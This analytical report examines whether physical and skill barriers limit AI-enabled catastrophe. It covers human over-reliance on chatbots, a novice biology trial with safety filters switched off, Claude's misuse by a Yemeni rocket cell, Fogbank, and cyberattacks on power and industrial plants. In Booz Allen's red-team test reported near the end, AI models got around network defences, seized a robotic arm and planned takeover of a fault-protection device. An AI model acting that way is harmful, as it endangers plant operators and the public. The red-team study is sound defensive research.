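The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. It had a larger effect on whether those who rejected wrong advice found the correct answer. In the pooled data, people under time pressure did both in only 6.2 per cent of cases. A deadline may therefore reduce accuracy mainly by leaving no time to work out a better answer. When the chatbot was correct, it made up for much of the lost time. Participants who used it at least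 twice still answered 71.3 per cent of those questions correctly under the limit.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good answers from bad ones, not simply more suspicious.

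But the table shows that a large gap remained between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. Motivated people also gained less from the chatbot. By the same calculation as before, it would have had to be correct about 53 per cent of the time to improve on their unaided score. It was correct on only about half the questions, so they did about as well with it as without it.

Shaw and Nave combined the payments with the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. This matters for intelligence work, where accuracy is easy to reward but quick feedback is hard to provide. An analyst may wait months to learn what a ship was carrying, or never find out. Feedback is easier to get in hospitals, where a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the doctor was right.

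### Confidence and trust

Participants with access to the chatbot in the first experiment were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people were as confident on questions where the AI was wrong as on those where it was right. Still, each additional 10 points of confidence on a question went with about 22 per cent higher odds of being correct. A reviewer could therefore learn something from asking how sure an analyst is, but would still need to check the answer.

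People who said they trusted AI more were worse at rejecting its mistakes. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People who did better on a short test of reasoning were less likely to follow wrong answers in that experiment, though not in the second. Like the mammography results, these findings come from comparing different people, so they do not show that anyone's reasoning had weakened.

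*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is a preprint and tested a narrow kind of puzzle in a single session. An analyst who had used a chatbot for a year might have learned where it goes wrong, or might have stopped checking for errors. Shaw and Nave suggest that AI systems could display confidence scores or uncertainty warnings to prompt people to think, but they did not test this.

### Surveys of critical thinking

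People often cite two surveys from 2025 as evidence that AI is already weakening critical thinking. For "The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking", researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. All of them regularly used generative AI, and they described 936 examples of using it at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers also said they spent less time gathering information and producing work, and more time checking and combining the AI's output.

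This fits Shaw and Nave's results on trust, but the survey relied on workers' descriptions of their own thinking. People who accept an answer without noticing a problem cannot report that they failed to check for it. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement, since a worker may be right to trust AI to tidy up a table.

Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain for "AI Tools in Society" (2025) and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. The correlation was about −0.68. Squaring that gives 0.46, so differences in AI use could statistically account for nearly half of the variation in scores. This is a very strong relationship for a survey of behaviour, and it may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since participants reported their own AI use and at least some of their own thinking habits.

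Weaker critical thinking could also lead people to use AI more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often, and a few puzzles with a chatbot could not plausibly have created that trait. If such people also use AI less in everyday life, heavy users would score lower on critical thinking even if AI had no effect on them. Neither survey measured a loss of ability.

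### Handing over personal judgement

Conversation records avoid the problem of self-report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The study looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone. The user might come away with false beliefs, have their moral judgement replaced by the AI's, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

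Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. The rates depended strongly on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

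These figures mostly describe what could have happened to users, and signs that it had happened were even rarer. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, people had acted on the AI's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it.

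Claude models classified the conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifications with human ratings on a four-level scale and found that more than 95 per cent were within one level. That standard is too loose for counting severe cases reliably, since a conversation that a person rated as moderate and Claude rated as severe would count as agreement.

The low figure for software is little reassurance about unchecked work. The researchers first filtered out purely technical uses of Claude because these had little to do with a user's values, so a programmer who accepted a page of faulty code without reading it might not be counted at all. A false claim about a ship's cargo would count as fabricated information only if the classifier detected that it was false, and a convincing invention can look much like a correct answer in a transcript.

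Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from deskilling. In their example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation loses a skill without losing any power over their life. Losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on it. On this view, an analyst who forgets how to format a report has lost little, but one who can no longer tell whether the evidence supports a conclusion cannot do the main work of an analyst.

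In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. More capable models might have encouraged people to delegate more to them, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

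Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had visibly acted against their own values, but still higher than average when they had come to believe something false, probably because they did not realise it. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences, and a company that relied on such ratings alone could end up rewarding answers that encourage people to defer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores Claude's possible answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were in a set of artificial conversations designed to invite them.

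## Skilled hands in the laboratory and workshop

In the Chinese ship case, the American forces already had aircraft, weapons and a trained boarding party. A group that wants to make a biological weapon usually has to get the equipment and find or train skilled people, and Vinanzi's objection to the virus scenario relies on that difficulty. An AI can explain a procedure, but somebody has to carry it out in a laboratory. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the skill people can learn from a screen and how many people already have it.

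### What written instructions leave out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study the sociology of technology. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so documents alone cannot pass it on effectively.

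The words in brackets matter a great deal for AI. Some know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down. Once somebody does, or films an expert at work, an AI system can learn it and repeat it to anyone. Other know-how, such as how to balance on a bicycle, can be learned only through practice. If laboratory skill is mostly unrecorded detail, it will become less of an obstacle as AI systems learn more of that detail, but the obstacle will last longer if the skill comes mostly from practice.

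MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that the weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". This would happen if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. Anyone who later wanted to build a nuclear weapon would have to rediscover part of the craft. On this view, the reliance on tacit knowledge makes the weapons harder for newcomers to build and also allows the skill to be lost between generations.

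Individual skill is also not enough. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon, including physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics, but also institutions that can manage a large construction project. A chatbot might replace some of the specialists' advice, but it cannot so easily supply an organisation whose members admit when something is not working.

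### Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later taught his followers to hasten an apocalypse. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 elections, won hardly any votes and then turned to weapons of mass killing. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled some two dozen properties there. It was willing to spend millions more on weapons.

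The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make two biological weapons, and several times between 1990 and 1993 it released what it had produced, apparently without harming anyone. For a long time outsiders had little idea why the attacks failed, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the cult's chemical weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) filled in much of the story using interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

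Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the study's launch, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Center for a New American Security, 2011). Endo was trained in a neighbouring field, so his case suggests that this kind of skill can be quite narrow.

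The cult's organisation also hindered its weapons work. Its leaders ran the work themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Animal tests showed no effect, and a member who fell into a production tank nearly drowned but did not become ill. The cult went ahead with its attacks anyway. In autumn 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult feared a raid and dismantled its facilities, then resumed the work about two years later. Danzig thought paranoia had been an important source of disruption.

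Aum therefore had money, buildings and willing workers, but still failed. This supports Vinanzi's point about trained people more than his point about materials. Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome the first obstacle, several others would probably have stopped it. But he also attributes much of the failure to bungling, and warns that a better-run group might do better. The cult also kept trying after repeated failures.

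The same people succeeded with a chemical weapon. Their sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS. Danzig said that a properly trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, without the feel that growing bacteria requires. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects against some weapons more than others, and Aum's biological failure is weak evidence about the rest.

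A modern chatbot could have told Endo some of what a bacteriologist knows. It would have helped less with leaders who ignored their own failed tests, although a group that asked an AI for frank criticism might have heard things its members were afraid to say. The case of one unusual cult is not enough to determine how much difference an AI's help would make.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of AI advice in laboratory work, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience of the laboratory work involved. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from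 its genetic sequence.

One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

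The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The table compares the results with what experts and experienced forecasters had predicted:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Forecast for the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
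| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but one different result in each group would have put it ahead. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, their estimate was 1.32 times. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 per cent, this would mean a success rate of about 8.7 per cent, with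 a plausible range from about 4.6 to 15.5 per cent. Multiplying the typical gain across the three tasks (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42) would give almost three times, but this would be a mistake because people who succeed at one task are probably more likely to succeed at the others, and AI did not help equally with all of them.

People with AI also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The gap in cell culture narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants but passed it among those who attended nearly every session. However, the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

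Some of the findings fit the idea that bench skills are hard to learn from written advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how an experienced person's hands move. Over time, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

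Other findings fit poorly with the idea that beginners failed because they lacked manual skill. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with cell culture, because students traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Assembling DNA went much worse, and there the AI models often gave wrong information about sequences and materials. Those were failures of explicit knowledge, which better models can correct but more dexterity would not have fixed. Very few beginners completed the sequence in eight weeks, but the trial does not show that clumsy hands were the main reason.

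The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not consult an expert or study at home and had only eight weeks. A low individual success rate also offers less protection against an organisation that can recruit many people and keep the talented ones.

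### People who already have the skills

The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and they point to newer biology systems that make fewer errors with sequences and procedures.

A more basic limit is that they studied beginners. Beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas a working scientist can discard bad suggestions and use good ones. A simple model shows why this matters:

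P(success) = P(the plan is right) × P(the person can carry it out, given a right plan)

Suppose AI raises the chance of a right plan from 40 to 80 per cent, and that a novice can carry out a right plan one time in ten and a specialist seven times in ten. The novice's chance of success rises from 4 to 8 per cent, and the specialist's from 28 to 56 per cent. AI doubles the chance for both, but it adds 28 percentage points for the specialist and only 4 for the novice. A lack of tacit knowledge limits how much advice can help, so the same advice is more valuable to people who have that knowledge.

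AI developers' own statements have moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests placed the company's 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so its safeguards concentrated on novices who might try to recreate known weapons. By contrast, the company says its current models can help with a range of complex work. Its June 2026 system card (a report of safety findings about a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

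These are a company's judgements about its own product, not results from a trial in which skilled people worked at a bench with and without AI. Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on computer-based tests may exaggerate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Their participants were novices, though, so the finding may apply less to specialists.

The risk from AI can therefore grow even if Vinanzi is right that making a virus requires trained people. Universities, companies and government laboratories in many countries employ such people. Very few of them want to kill anyone, and most work among colleagues who might notice if they did. If AI mainly helps skilled people, protection increasingly depends on their intentions and on the people around them.

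### A rocket workshop in Yemen

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a cell in northern Yemen with a workshop had used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket, and was also working on two longer-range missile programmes. The software was meant to steer and stabilise the weapons. Anthropic says the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers, assigning separate copies to write code, do research and review the work.

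The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours members of the cell were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had deployed a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that could run without Claude.

Accounts differ on who these people were. The National calls them the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Anthropic did not name a group, and Mint's *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen* describes them as unidentified. Anthropic is also the only source for what happened in the conversations, and it acknowledges seeing only part of the programme. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rocket failed because of Claude's code, a hardware fault or something else.

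Anthropic described three other weapons-development cases in the same report, and in all four the people already had access to hardware and knew how to work with it. Only the Yemeni cell held a live field test. In the other cases the work got as far as software, documents, simulations or code loaded onto circuit boards. The physical steps still took time and equipment, and the failed test shows that they can expose mistakes a simulation misses.

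But the case also weakens the claim that AI supplies only knowledge. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, notes that improving a weapon has typically required expert labour and judgement. The Yemeni cell seems to have replaced some of that labour with AI. AI can reduce the number of skilled people a group needs to recruit for desk work, even if it cannot reduce the number who handle the rocket.

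David Reis of the AI security company Alice told The National that AI could give a particularly powerful boost to influence operations, which do not face the same physical constraints as weapons programmes. His comparison supports a limited form of Vinanzi's argument, that physical work slows attackers down, but gives much less support to the idea that it stops them. A guided rocket is far from a catastrophe in the sense used here. The case shows what AI can add to an existing workshop, but not whether the same help would enable a group to complete the much longer series of tasks needed to build a weapon that could kill millions.

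### Robots and laboratories for hire

Both Hong's novices and the Yemeni cell worked with their own hands. Hong and colleagues did not combine AI with tools that automate laboratory work, and they say their estimates may not apply to that combination.

Laboratories have used robots for decades to measure liquids and move samples. Some companies now run cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out much of the experiment. AI can write those instructions. In "Autonomous chemical research with large language models" (2023), Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and ran chemical reactions. People still had to carry the sample plates from one machine to another, but this didn't take much skill, and they made none of the decisions.

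An attacker who bought such robots would still need people to install them, adapt them to a new procedure and diagnose faults. Robots are good at repeating a procedure that somebody has already made to work. As Bainbridge argued about process plants, automation would take over the routine tasks and leave people with the difficult ones. The attacker would need fewer trained people, but those people might need a rarer mixture of biology and engineering skills. The robots would also add an expensive item to the list of materials.

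A remote laboratory solves that problem for the customer, since its own staff have the skills. But the customer then has to persuade the laboratory to accept the work:

P(success) = P(the laboratory accepts the work) × P(the work succeeds, given acceptance)

Suppose automation raised the second probability to 60 per cent, roughly ten times the rate at which Hong's novices completed their core sequence. If the laboratory turned away 95 per cent of harmful requests, a malicious customer would have a 3 per cent chance of success, below the novices' rate. If it turned away only half, the chance would be 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how protection could come to depend mainly on the quality of the screening rather than the difficulty of the work.

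The people who screen requests would then face the problems described in the hospital and intelligence cases. If an AI tool judged a request harmless, a reviewer might accept that verdict without looking closely. A reviewer who had never worked at a bench might not recognise a suspicious experiment. Loss of skill could therefore weaken a physical barrier that still looked intact because the locked doors and staff were the same.

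A trial of people working by hand can't measure how fast this change is happening. A trial like Hong's could give some participants strictly supervised access to laboratory automation, with harmless materials, and measure how much this narrows the gap between novices and specialists. Until someone runs such a trial, Vinanzi's claim about skilled hands is better supported for today's laboratories than for laboratories in ten or twenty years.

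### Relearning to make Fogbank

Practical knowledge can also disappear from the institutions that depend on it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons scientists were recording their know-how in secret archives because they feared that Cold War skills were fading. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory warned that without the archive, the country might be unable to maintain its nuclear weapons in 10 or 20 years.

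The US government used to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its nuclear warheads. It stopped production and dismantled the facility after a decision in the early 1990s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office, says the NNSA recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. The NNSA spent $69 million on production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

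The two agencies disagreed about what had been lost. GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". GAO blamed sparse documentation and the departure of nearly everyone who knew the production process. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied forgetting the recipe and said that any new production line for such a complex material brings difficulties. But it conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder.

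Management also caused some of the delay. According to GAO, NNSA set an unrealistic schedule for the new facility, and disagreements over safety guidelines delayed it further. The programme manager had no authority over construction, and the agency had planned to practise in an existing pilot plant but did not. The $69 million therefore cannot be attributed to lost skill alone.

For the technical explanation, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points to a 2009 Los Alamos article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The original material had contained an impurity that turned out to matter, but nobody had documented its role. The new team purified one ingredient more thoroughly than its predecessors had, which made the product worse. Once the team understood why, it could control the impurity deliberately.

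The first generation of workers may never have known this. Their process worked, and they didn't need to know exactly why as long as they kept running it. Fogbank is therefore only partly a case of deskilling, since some of the knowledge was in the routine and not in anyone's head. Better records might not have preserved that knowledge, because people can write down only what they have noticed. An AI trained on those records would have had the same gap.

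The loss was also reversible. NNSA said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns for disarmament, argues that the agency only had to give the work some priority. But the government had well-funded laboratories, scientists in related fields and time for failed attempts. A country restoring a lost skill during an emergency might have none of these.

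It was obvious that nobody was practising once the United States stopped making Fogbank. When AI takes over a task, however, the product keeps arriving, and people may not discover what they can no longer do until the AI stops working. This is safer in one respect, because a working automated process preserves routines that a closed factory loses, but it also removes the most visible reason to keep training people.

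Losing dangerous skills can make the world safer. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of what would make nuclear disarmament hard to reverse. Similarly, if machines took over most bench work in biology, attackers might find fewer trained people to recruit. But governments would also have fewer people to call on in an epidemic. Aum could keep trying after years of failure, while doctors and public health laboratories might have only weeks to respond to a new disease.

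## Attacks on power stations and industrial plants

Vinanzi's other example of a physical obstacle is the nuclear plant. Making a virus takes skilled manual work at every stage, but computers already control much of the machinery in a power station. An attacker who can send commands to those computers does not need to touch anything. A plant's protection from such an attack therefore depends on how well its owners have separated its computers from the outside world, and on how much damage the machinery can do when it receives a harmful command.

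### Office networks, control systems and air gaps

Industrial companies run two kinds of computer systems. The office network handles email, payroll and documents. Control systems, which engineers call operational technology (OT), read sensors and operate valves, motors and switches. An intruder on the office network can steal or scramble data, but an intruder in the control systems can break equipment or hurt people.

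Companies often connect a plant's control systems to their office network, because managers want production figures and engineers want to diagnose faults remotely. They usually put firewalls between the two to restrict traffic. An air gap removes the connection, so nobody can send the machinery commands over the internet. But staff and contractors still have to bring in equipment and software updates, which can carry malicious software. An attacker therefore needs somebody on site to bring it in, knowingly or not. This is the kind of dependence on people that Vinanzi means.

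Plants also have safety layers that limit the damage if an attacker gains control. Many relief valves are opened by the pressure itself, regardless of any computer command. A plant may have a separate system that shuts it down when a reading passes a limit, and a nuclear reactor has backup cooling and usually a thick containment building. To cause a disaster, an attacker has to defeat several of these layers at once. Several layers protect much better than one only if they do not share a weakness.

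### What past attacks damaged

The best-known attack on an isolated plant is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It targeted Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector* (Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer, 2024), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, describes how the worm made centrifuges spin until they broke. Iran continued enriching uranium, though the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated at the time that the country might have lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

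Stuxnet showed that an air gap doesn't put a plant completely out of reach. But its makers, allegedly the United States and Israel, needed a way into the site and a detailed understanding of the equipment. It targeted enrichment centrifuges rather than a reactor, so it could delay enrichment but not cause a meltdown.

In 2019 intruders got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant. According to NDTV, their malware was built to collect information, and the control systems were safe because they were isolated. The case is better evidence for isolation than against it, at least when attackers seem to want information, although NDTV treats it as a sign that isolation is not foolproof. Stuxnet did prove that isolation can fail. Stolen information can also help somebody plan a later attack. In 2014 hackers allegedly working for North Korea stole reactor blueprints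 and employees' details from a South Korean nuclear operator, though the government said they had not reached any control systems.

A British power plant shut down for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack. The Sunday Telegraph blamed hackers linked to Iran, according to the Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said it never put the wider energy system at risk. A government source told the Telegraph that the site was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*. The plant was far too small for its owner to be legally required to report the attack. The Irish Times' account does not make clear whether the hackers stopped the machinery or staff shut it down as a precaution.

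At about the same time, attackers disrupted dozens of American wastewater plants. Some places flooded or lost water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. Ynetnews reports that 12 states were affected, while Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports at least seven. Nobody has publicly attributed the British or American attacks to AI.

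| Target | Effect on control systems | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (revealed 2010) | Yes | Perhaps 1,000 broken centrifuges |
| South Korean nuclear operator (2014) | None, according to the government | Stolen blueprints and staff details |
| Kudankulam, India (2019) | None | Spying on the administrative network |
| Small British generator (2026) | Unclear | Four days offline |
| American water and wastewater plants (2026) | Apparently | Flooding, low pressure, advice to boil water |
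| Israeli food producer (2026) | Yes | Destroyed refrigeration compressors |

The Israeli case comes from a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the attackers never affected any machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the rarity of physical damage to a shortage of people who both want to wreck a plant and understand its engineering. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will destroy a particular compressor takes experience in refrigeration. Another group wrote malware for Israeli water plants but left the harmful part unfinished, and a coding mistake made the malware delete itself.

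This resembles the account of biological weapons in which the main obstacle is a shortage of trained people. But tacit knowledge probably protects plants less than it protects against home-made pathogens. Much of what an attacker needs to know about a compressor is in manuals and textbooks, which AI models can read. The attacker also doesn't need the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo's virologist lacked, because the plant's own machinery carries out the command.

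### Why a meltdown is unlikely

Dias and colleagues judge that there is "only a small possibility" of a cyberattack causing a meltdown or a significant release of radiation, because nuclear plants have redundant safety features, such as backup cooling. The fuel still needs cooling after a reactor shuts down because it continues to give off heat. Shutdown is a safety response that the reactor's designers intended, and an attacker who caused one would also have to keep every form of cooling from working for long enough to melt the fuel.

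They give no numerical probability for this, and their source for the safety features is the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry. They also describe a sector that started late on computer security and discloses little about its failures. The company that runs Britain's Sellafield nuclear site pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over security gaps from 2019 to 2023. A short list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that plants are safe. The argument from backup cooling is stronger because it does not depend on how many attacks operators have not disclosed. It also holds against a very capable AI, as long as some backups work without the computers under attack.

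Layers of protection have failed together before. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out almost all the backup power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A cyberattack with the same result would be terrible, but it would harm far fewer people than a tenth of the world's population, which is Grey and Segerie's threshold for catastrophe.

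Losing electricity is a more plausible result than a meltdown. Dias and colleagues warn that stopping a nuclear plant that supplies a large part of a grid's steady power could disrupt transport, government and hospitals, and some people might die. NS Energy adds that the heavy rotating machinery in such plants helps keep the grid's frequency stable, so losing one could cause blackouts even if other plants had enough generating capacity. Britain could lose one small generator without a blackout. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to cut off a large share of the electricity supply in one country, and probably in several, for weeks.

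An attack can also stop a plant without damaging it. According to *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026), the British government's 2026 register of national risks includes a malicious attack on a civil nuclear site. In the register's scenario, normal operations stop until investigators have shown that the critical systems are unaffected. The power company EDF pointed out that this is not a safety failure. Stopping is a sensible precaution at one plant, but an attacker might shut down several at once by making their operators unsure whether the control systems were safe.

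Air gaps may become less common. Some small modular reactors, compact designs that companies hope to build in large numbers, will let operators run several from one distant control room, which usually rules out an air gap. Dias and colleagues think the overall effect on security is mixed, because designers can build protection into a new reactor from the start, whereas older plants predate such standards. As of early 2024, only five small modular reactor designs were operating or under construction, so Vinanzi's description still fits most nuclear plants.

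### Official forecasts for 2028

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review on 3 November 2026. It forecast that criminals or others are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). In ransomware attacks, hackers scramble a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. British government assessments normally use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent.

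News reports illustrated the forecast with power stations, airports and hospitals. But the official definition of critical infrastructure also covers food and finance, and most ransomware attacks hit office computers. The forecast would come true if a gang used AI-written malware to encrypt one food company's payroll files, even if AI never took control of a power station or caused a disaster there.

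Attacks on office computers can stop physical work, and an air gap around the machines offers little protection against this. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* cites the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as an example of severe and prolonged disruption. A company that cannot process orders or be sure its machines are safe may have to stop production, even if nobody has sent those machines a harmful command.

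The NCSC expects AI to make existing weaknesses easier to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the coming danger on outdated systems and neglected upgrades, and did not think AI had created new forms of attack. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he said attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale". That scale matters for catastrophic risk because earlier attacks lacked it. Stuxnet's makers put great effort into attacking one plant, while an AI that repeats the same work with little effort could threaten many plants with the same old equipment.

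In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. AI agents have since broken into real organisations' computers without a person directing each step, so that expectation already looks less likely to hold. But those break-ins did not damage an industrial plant.

### AI in test plants and in real attacks

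The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services, tested leading AI models on a replica of a factory in Virginia. The replica had hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm, and no connection to anything outside. According to Help Net Security, the models achieved all eight goals the company had set, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model went from the outer edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen gave the models no engineering documents, and in a single run they did work that had previously taken several specialists days.

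These results cast serious doubt on the idea that a shortage of expertise will keep protecting factories. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but the models often got around them. They also produced plans for taking over a device that cuts the power during an electrical fault. This suggests that attackers may be able to reach safety systems connected to the network too, though they could not reach a spring-loaded valve this way.

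But the parts of the replica were connected to one another, so the test had no air gap between the models and the machinery. The replica also represented a factory, not a reactor. The models needed human approval before any physical action, so nobody tested how they would behave without it. Moving a robotic arm is much easier than working out which movement would wreck a particular plant, a skill that Kaspersky's review found to be rare. The eight achieved goals also don't establish a success rate, which would require many repeated runs.

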